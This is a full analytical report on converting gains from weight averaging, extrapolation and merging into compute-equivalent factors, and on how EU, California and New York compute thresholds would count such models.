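Davidson and colleagues sometimes assumed that a benchmark score rises by the same number of points each time compute grows by a given factor. In one experiment on mathematics problems, using 200 times the pre-training compute raised the score from 52% to 72%, and a better way of checking answers raised it by 8 points. They therefore converted the 8-point gain to a $200^{8/20}$-fold increase in pre-training compute, or about 8-fold.

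The assumption can be badly wrong. For a model fine-tuned on scientific text, with each answer chosen by a vote among many attempts, the same method gave a factor of 1.2 million on MATH. Davidson and colleagues say some of these estimates seem implausibly high. As compute increases, scores tend to rise slowly when a model can solve almost nothing, quickly in the middle of the range and slowly again near the maximum. Where they rise slowly, a small improvement converts into a huge factor that is a poor measure of the technique's benefit.

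The comparison by Tian and colleagues, in which an averaged model beat a decayed one by 1.28 points over 41 benchmarks, shows how much the answer depends on the assumed slope:

| Points gained from ten times the compute | Factor for a gain of 1.28 points |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 1.34 |
| 20 | 1.16 |

The conversion also magnifies measurement error. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, an error of 2 points multiplies or divides the factor by about 1.6. An error of that size could turn a factor of 1.34 into 0.85, which would mean that averaging lowered the score.

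The averaged model in that experiment had a higher language-modelling loss than the decayed one, so converting the loss would give a factor below 1, even though converting the benchmark scores gives a factor above 1. Loss is the safer basis for general claims about pre-training, because scaling laws fit it closely and it is averaged over very many tokens. It can still fail to reflect what users care about, and it is of little use after preference training or reinforcement learning, which don't train the model to predict ordinary text.

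More pre-training compute tends to improve many skills together, whereas a weight operation can improve one and damage another. A merge that gains in mathematics but loses in code therefore needs a separate factor for each field, above 1 for mathematics and below 1 for code.

### Converting a saving in steps

If a technique reaches a target in fewer steps, the factor is the baseline's step count divided by the technique's. The averaged models on AlgoPerf needed 78% of the baseline's steps, which gives a factor of $1/0.78 = 1.28$. The saving in GPU-hours was smaller and gives a factor of 1.16 or 1.18.

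A saving like this measures how much less compute the improved method needs, while the four-step method measures how much more the ordinary method would need to match the improved one. Davidson and colleagues point out that the two figures can differ if the gain changes with scale.

The baseline is a more serious problem. The first of the four steps requires an ordinary model trained as efficiently as possible, but the AlgoPerf baseline was following a schedule designed for a longer run, so its learning rate was still high when the averaged model reached the target. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* found that averaged checkpoints from a long run score about as well as a run whose learning rate decays faster. A developer who had planned a shorter run from the start might therefore have reached the target almost as soon without averaging, and the factor measured against that run would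 be close to 1.

### Converting a saving in one stage

Extrapolating a reinforcement-learning run shortens only that stage. Let $P$ be the compute for pre-training, $R$ the compute for full reinforcement learning and $f$ the fraction of it that the developer still carries out. If the extrapolated model performs as well as the fully trained one, the factor for the whole run is

$$\frac{P+R}{P+fR}.$$

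For its two smaller models, RELEX used the first 15% of the steps. NExt, the method of Chen and colleagues that alternates extrapolation with training, kept 62.5%. The whole-run factor depends heavily on how large $R$ is:

| Reinforcement-learning compute | Factor at $f = 0.15$ | Factor at $f = 0.625$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% of pre-training | 1.002 | 1.001 |
| 10% of pre-training | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| Equal to pre-training | 1.74 | 1.23 |
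| 85% of the total | 3.60 | 1.47 |

The first row corresponds to InstructGPT. Davidson and colleagues estimate that its reinforcement learning used about 0.2% as much compute as pre-training, so removing nearly all of the reinforcement learning would have saved almost no compute.

The share has since grown, at least for some developers. Cursor trains coding models for its own programming tool. According to its *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), it scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further than for the previous version and used more compute for post-training than had gone into pre-training the base model. Cursor says that 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, which starts from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, went into additional training. That figure may include more than reinforcement learning, so the last row of the table is an upper limit for such a model.

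These are a company's claims about its own products, and a developer that builds on somebody else's base model may divide its compute differently from one that does both stages of training itself. Epoch AI, a research institute, also cautions that there is little public data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the method has probably become much more compute-efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models. A factor of 1.74 is therefore plausible for some recent models, but nobody outside the largest laboratories can say whether it applies to those laboratories' models.

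The value of $f$ is also uncertain, because a given fraction of the steps does not always use the same fraction of the compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides a reinforcement-learning budget into writing answers, updating the weights and evaluating rewards. The balance among these can shift during a run. Suppose compute per step is proportional to answer length, and answers grow steadily from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens over the run. The first 15% of the steps then uses only 8.6% of the compute. If answers became shorter instead, those steps would use more than 15% of the compute.

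The formula also gives different results in FLOP and in money. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which uses processors inefficiently. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes, in a cost model for released systems, that pre-training achieves 15% to 35% of a processor's peak speed. For reinforcement learning, the paper gives 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. Suppose pre-training achieves 25% and reinforcement learning 5%. If reinforcement learning takes a tenth as many FLOP as pre-training, it takes half as many GPU-hours. With $f = 0.15$, extrapolation gives a factor of 1.08 in FLOP but 1.40 in GPU-hours.

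Finally, the full run may not be an efficient baseline. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* trained each model until its accuracy levelled off. If an ordinary run would have reached the same score after 300 of the 500 steps, the fair comparison is between 300 steps and 75, and with $R = P$ the factor falls from 1.74 to $1.60/1.15 = 1.39$.

### Why the factors can't simply be multiplied

Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate factors for several improvements and got 21.7, but the model with all the improvements had a gain of only 7.9. Davidson and colleagues had suspected something similar for techniques that improve performance on the same task.

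Averaging and learning-rate decay are an example of this, because they remove the same noise. Suppose a model has a reducible loss of 0.30, of which 0.02 comes from bouncing between the valley walls, and that either method alone removes nine tenths of that 0.02. With $a = 0.15$, each method alone lowers the loss by 0.018, which is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1.51. Multiplying the two factors gives 2.28. But if averaging could remove nine tenths of the noise that decay leaves, the two together would lower the loss by 0.0198, which is equivalent to a factor of only 1.58. Adding averaging to a decayed run would then be equivalent to about 4% more compute. The true figure is probably lower, because the remaining errors of checkpoints late in a decay are less independent.

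The gains from extrapolation and longer training overlap in much the same way. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, training on all the preference data instead of a fifth of it raised the win rate by 4.4 points, and extrapolating from the model trained on a fifth raised it by 8.4. Doing both raised it by 7.3 points, less than extrapolation alone. Extrapolation helps most when training stopped early and adds less after longer training.

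Multiplying two savings can also understate the combined gain when they come from different stages. Suppose $R = P$, and a developer cuts pre-training to 78% and reinforcement learning to 15%. The first saving alone gives a factor of $2/1.78 = 1.12$ and the second alone gives 1.74, for a product of 1.95. But the remaining compute is $0.78P + 0.15P$, so the real factor is $2/0.93 = 2.15$. The product is too low because each saving shrinks the total, which makes the other saving a larger share of it. Adding up the compute of each stage gives the correct factor, provided that the shorter pre-training still produces an equally good starting point for reinforcement learning.

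### Which compute to count

The factor depends on whether the developer counts the compute used to fine-tune the models being merged. Suppose each of nine specialists took 1% as much compute as pre-training their base, and the merged model performs like a base trained with 5% more compute. The factor is 1.05 if the developer counts only the base's compute. But the specialists add 9%, so counting them lowers the factor to $1.05/1.09 = 0.96$, and longer pre-training would have been a better use of the compute.

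A developer who downloads nine public specialists uses no compute to train them, so the 1.05 figure applies. The right figure for estimating the compute needed to build the merged model from scratch is 0.96. If a developer trained the candidates anyway, as in a search for good fine-tuning settings, the ordinary model also depended on that search, so the search's compute counts toward both models.

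Failed extrapolations lower the average saving. A failure usually wastes little compute, because the developer can resume training from the last real checkpoint, but it saves nothing. Suppose a forecast from the first 15% of reinforcement learning works seven times in ten, and the developer trains to the end the other three times. On average, the developer carries out $0.7 \times 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.405$ of the reinforcement learning. With $R = P$, the factor is 1.42 instead of 1.74. This assumes that the developer recognises the failures, which is difficult without knowing the score that full training would have reached.

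The compute for testing candidates and optimising coefficients, as in GRIP, belongs in the total too. It matters most when the operation saves little or each test requires long written answers.

A wider account would include all the experiments that came before the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the figures were 22.6% and 12.3% over slightly later periods. The remaining spending included experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If averaging cut the cost of final runs by 22% and changed nothing else, it would save about 2% of OpenAI's research and development compute budget and 5% of MiniMax's. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to use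 processors less efficiently.

### A one-off shift or faster growth

A fixed factor moves a developer forward once. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a factor of 1.25 is worth

$$\frac{\ln 1.25}{\ln 4.1} = 0.16 \text{ years},$$

or about two months. The developer reaches each later level of performance two months sooner than it otherwise would, but its progress from then on is no faster. A factor of 1.08 is worth about three weeks and a factor of 1.74 nearly five months. If other improvements in training are raising efficiency at the same time, the same factors are worth less time.

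A weight operation raises the growth rate directly only if its factor keeps increasing. This can appear to happen even when the method stays the same. Suppose reinforcement learning grows from a tenth of pre-training compute to an equal amount over two years, while extrapolation continues to replace 85% of that compute. The whole-run factor rises from 1.08 to 1.74, or 27% a year. This growth can't continue indefinitely because the factor can't exceed $1/f$, which is 6.7 in this case.

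Gundlach and colleagues describe a similar effect of the baseline for a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The series gains about 63% a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs, but has a constant advantage of about 2x over transformers that use all their weights for every token. A claimed growth rate for weight operations would likewise mean little without a fixed baseline, such as a well-decayed single run at each scale.

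Weight operations could also affect the growth rate indirectly by reducing the compute that research requires. Averaging lets a team estimate how a run would perform after decay without running the decay, and extrapolation might do the same for reinforcement learning. A team could use the saved compute to run more experiments and find other improvements sooner. The effect is likely to be modest, because using less compute per experiment speeds up research only to the extent that compute, rather than ideas or staff time, limits it.

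## How compute rules treat averaged, extrapolated and merged models

Some laws place extra duties on developers of AI models trained with more than a set number of FLOP. Averaging, extrapolating or merging weights can improve a model while adding almost nothing to the FLOP used. Whether a law covers the resulting model therefore depends on how much of the earlier training counts toward the threshold.

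### Why regulators count training compute

Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is the best available first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate it before training begins, because it depends mainly on the planned number of weights and the amount of data. A company that rents out processors can check it without seeing the model. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold exempts small developers. And because scaling laws link compute to loss, a developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold will usually get a less capable model.

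Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for risk. They want a compute threshold to trigger notification and testing, and the test results to determine which protective measures the developer must take.

The main objection is that a model can improve a lot after the large training run that the threshold was designed to measure. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this and cite estimates that later enhancements can be worth 5 to 20 times the training compute. They still recommend counting only pre-training compute because researchers fitted the scaling laws to it, fine-tuning adds little to the total, and developers fine-tune the same model so often that repeated measurement would be impractical.

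The second reason is weaker now. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning used around 1% of pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. But a rule that counted only pre-training would miss most of the compute used to train a model like Cursor's Composer 2.5.

### What the EU counts

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP. The provider, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

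An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to count compute for merged and averaged models. When a developer combines model weights, "the training compute used to train the combined model weights should be included" in the cumulative total, so the developer can't report only the compute used for the merge itself. The same rule covers a model that starts from existing weights.

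Other parts of the annex matter for weight operations too:

- *Discarded data.* If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.
- *Evaluation.* Purely diagnostic testing doesn't count. The annex doesn't say whether this covers tests used to choose merging coefficients, which do help to improve the model.
- *Failed experiments.* Their compute doesn't count if they contributed only lessons for the researchers.
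- *Distillation.* The compute used to train the teacher model doesn't count, although generating private training data with it does.

Oddly, the last exclusion means that the training of several specialists counts if a developer merges them and releases the result, but not if the developer uses the merged model as a teacher for a new model, as with Granite Embedding R2.

The annex doesn't mention extrapolation. It also doesn't specify how to treat pre-training shared by several merged models, and that choice can change the total substantially.

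### One merged model, five totals

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per weight per token, this takes $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The developer then fine-tunes eight specialists from it, using $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for each, and averages their weights. Including the base model's training, each specialist took $9.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train.

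The averaging takes $1.6 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP and testing a few candidate merges about $10^{19}$, both negligible next to the training.

| What counts | Calculation | Total FLOP | Above $10^{25}$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The merge and its tests | $1.6 \times 10^{12} + 10^{19}$ | $10^{19}$ | No |
| Pre-training only | $9 \times 10^{24}$ | $9 \times 10^{24}$ | No |
| One lineage: the base and one specialist | $9 \times 10^{24} + 2 \times 10^{23}$ | $9.2 \times 10^{24}$ | No |
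| All inputs, with shared pre-training counted once | $9 \times 10^{24} + 8 \times (2 \times 10^{23})$ | $1.06 \times 10^{25}$ | Yes |
| The full total of every specialist, added up | $8 \times (9.2 \times 10^{24})$ | $7.36 \times 10^{25}$ | Yes |

The last total counts the same pre-training eight times, although it ran only once. For an average of ten checkpoints from the end of one run, the same method would give a total nearly ten times the run's compute. The fourth row best fits the phrase "cumulative amount of computation", but the Commission hasn't said explicitly that shared training counts once.

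Under that rule, the total for five specialists is exactly $10^{25}$, which doesn't exceed the threshold, but adding a sixth would exceed it. Since the first few specialists bring most of the benefit of merging, a developer could stay within the threshold and lose little performance.

The eight specialists' compute might add up to the higher total even if the developer never merges them. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and lists weight merging as one reason it is hard to say where one model ends and another begins. On a broad reading, the specialists are already versions of one model, but the Commission's guidelines don't settle whether parallel branches count this way.

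A total of $1.06 \times 10^{25}$ is also close enough to the threshold for measurement error to matter. The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%. A report of $9 \times 10^{24}$ would be within 30% of the true total, even though it leaves out all eight fine-tunings. But the margin is meant for honest uncertainty and doesn't entitle a provider to omit training it knows about.

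Exceeding the compute threshold creates a presumption that the provider can contest. It can submit benchmark results to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced models, whose capabilities the Commission expects to rise over time. The provider of a merged model just above $10^{25}$ FLOP might have a good case. But the provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

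### When someone else does the merging

When a company modifies a model that another company built, the European Commission considers the modifying company the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

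For the base model in the example, a third is $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The eight fine-tunings took $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or 18% of the base's compute, so a company that did all of them itself would stay below the limit. The company would need 16 such specialists to exceed the limit. If it had downloaded the specialists and only merged them, its own compute would be negligible. The guidelines don't specify whether the compute behind downloaded specialists counts towards the limit.

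The limit is much lower when the original model's compute is unknown and the company can't estimate it. For an original model without systemic risk, the limit is a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP, because $10^{23}$ is the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. Training one specialist would take six times that much compute. For an original model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP.

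The one-third test and the counting annex can therefore conflict. Suppose a company downloads the base and the eight specialists, averages them and offers the result in the EU. If all inputs count, the merged model's total under the annex is above $10^{25}$ FLOP. But the company's own modification is far below a third, so the indicative one-third test doesn't make the company the provider. The base model's developer is a provider, but only of the base model, which took $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. It is unclear who, if anyone, would have to notify the Commission.

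Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines state who must ensure that a modification below the threshold complies with the rules. The law firm interprets this omission to mean that the original provider remains responsible, even though it didn't make the change and may not know about it.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* defends the high limit because it lets most developers build on existing models without heavy duties. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, objects that downstream companies may find the compute hard to measure, and that some changes need little compute but greatly affect a model's risks. The second objection applies well to weight operations, since Choudhary and colleagues found that the choice of merging recipe alone can decide whether a model keeps its refusals.

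### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that mainly postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarizes the changes and lists none to the compute threshold. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged.

The Commission may still change the threshold, which it can do without a new act of parliament, and it can also add benchmarks. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from February listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The note ranked the criteria for systemic risk lower, although these could have helped to identify capable models below the threshold.

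The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, one about safety, security and outside evaluations and the other about training data and copyright, neither of which was about counting compute.

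According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and intends to use its formal powers when those discussions fail. The Office may therefore make its first decision about a merged model in private. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

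### The wording in California and New York

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The merged model in the example would be far below this threshold, but if every figure were ten times as large, the total would be $1.06 \times 10^{26}$ and the same question would arise.

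The law doesn't mention merging. When one company trains the base and all eight specialists, each fine-tuning is a later modification by the developer to an earlier model, so there is a good argument for adding up their compute. The argument is weaker for downloaded specialists, because the wording refers to modifications by "the developer". It is also unclear whether a merge is a material modification. Merging takes almost no compute, but "material" could refer to its effect on the model.

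The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also used a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, combined with a minimum compute cost of $100 million. But it separately covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. A developer who distilled a large merged model could therefore have fallen under the bill even with a small training run, whereas the EU's annex leaves out the teacher's training. Before signing the bill in December 2025, the governor agreed with the legislature on amendments that bring the law closer to California's.

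### Counting the whole project

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for such counts. It doesn't discuss merging, but three of the principles are directly relevant to it.

The first approach is to count all the compute a developer spends on a project, including abandoned branches. Suppose the developer trains eight specialists but merges only the best four. The compute that went into the merged weights is $9.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just below the EU threshold. Counting the four rejected specialists raises the total to $1.06 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is above it. Casper and colleagues would include the rejected specialists because training several models and choosing among them helped produce the result. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI companies, for recommending that developers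 leave such branches out.

The second principle exempts open resources that a developer gets for free from others. Records of their compute are often missing, and anyone can already use them. This gives very different totals from the EU's annex, which has no such exemption for model weights:

| Who trained the models | EU annex, shared training counted once | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
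| The developer trained everything | $1.06 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.06 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Downloaded base, own specialists | $1.06 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Everything downloaded | $1.06 \times 10^{25}$ | about $10^{19}$ |

Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count a developer's own recent releases, for example those from the six months before a project begins. Otherwise a company could publish its base model, download it again and restart its compute count from zero. They also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so eight partners couldn't each train one specialist and leave the total uncounted.

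The third principle requires an itemised report that outsiders can audit. For a merge, the report could list every input model, who trained it, how much compute went into it and any training it shares with the others. A regulator could then apply whichever counting rule it prefers. But Casper and colleagues do not settle how to treat closely related models from the same base, which are the usual inputs to a merge. They suggest that lawmakers might regulate developers or families of models instead.

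### Extrapolation lowers the count

Merging raises the question of which past training to count, whereas extrapolation is hard to account for because it stands in for training that never took place. Suppose a developer plans $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of pre-training and the same amount of reinforcement learning, for a total of $1.2 \times 10^{25}$. If it runs only the first 15% of the reinforcement learning and extrapolates the rest, it uses $6.9 \times 10^{24}$. In the best case, the model performs like one trained with compute above the EU threshold, but the compute actually used is below the threshold however it is counted.

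EU rules partly address this gap by letting the European Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even when its compute is below the threshold, if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. But someone has to notice such a model first, whereas providers must report models above the threshold.

This example is still hypothetical, because nobody has shown that a developer can skip such a large share of a frontier reinforcement-learning run.

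### Three ways to change the rules

A regulator could count the training compute of every input model and state that shared training counts once. This is the smallest change, and the EU is already close to it. It would require records of how each model was trained, which are manageable for a company's own models but often impossible to get for public ones. A higher count also doesn't mean a better model. Hitit and colleagues found that merging the same models, with the same total training compute, can raise or lower accuracy depending on the method.

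Requiring new tests after a material change would address the model's behaviour directly. The EU already asks providers of models with systemic risk to assess those risks throughout a model's life, at regular intervals and before key decisions, but it doesn't list averaging, extrapolating or merging weights as a trigger for a new assessment. Providers of other general-purpose models must keep their documentation up to date, unless an open-source exemption applies, but they don't have to repeat safety tests after a merge.

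SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Large developers must explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so they largely set the threshold themselves.

Published company policies have tended to define such changes by their effect on capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, since replaced, required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which adjusts for better training methods, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered every frontier model the company planned to release, but incremental updates only if they brought an unexpectedly large increase in capability. Under either policy, a weight operation on an existing model didn't by itself require a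 full new assessment. A gain equivalent to 1.74 times the compute would be well below Anthropic's fourfold threshold, although the six-month rule could apply.

These definitions are also partly circular, because a developer can't know that capability hardly changed without testing for it. Developers could solve this with moderate effort by running a short set of tests on each version they release after a weight operation, and a full assessment only if the results change. They wouldn't need to test the hundred candidates they rejected. The short set would need to cover refusals as well as capabilities, since merging can change one without the other.

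The most direct option is to base the legal threshold on measured capability, which would treat merged, extrapolated and conventionally trained models the same way. Heim and Koessler agree that capability tests are a better proxy for risk, but point out that they are harder to carry out and come too late for a first filter, because a model has to exist before anyone can test it. They favour using compute to identify which models to examine and capability tests to decide what happens next. This approach would miss a capable model whose compute was too low for it to be selected for examination.

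### Are the gains large enough to matter?

A regulator could reasonably reply that a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP was never precise enough for these differences to matter. Heim and Koessler argue that the exact method of measurement isn't critical because training compute is growing about fourfold a year. In the merging example, the specialists add 18% to the base model's compute, less than the 30% error the Commission accepts.

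Suppose the training compute of models between $10^{24}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If a weight operation is worth a factor of 1.04 in compute, the illustrative figure for adding averaging to a well-decayed run, about 2% of these models would be misclassified, because they would perform like ordinary models above the $10^{25}$ threshold. The share would be 10% for a factor of 1.25, and 24% for the factor of 1.74 from extrapolating most of a large reinforcement-learning stage.

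The reply is convincing for averaging, and a regulator worried about improvements left out of the compute count should look first at the techniques that improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would. The reply is less convincing for extrapolation, where the factor grows with the share of compute that developers use for reinforcement learning. It also addresses only general capability. A merge that removes a model's refusals may leave its benchmark scores and compute total unchanged, so no adjustment to a compute threshold would detect it.
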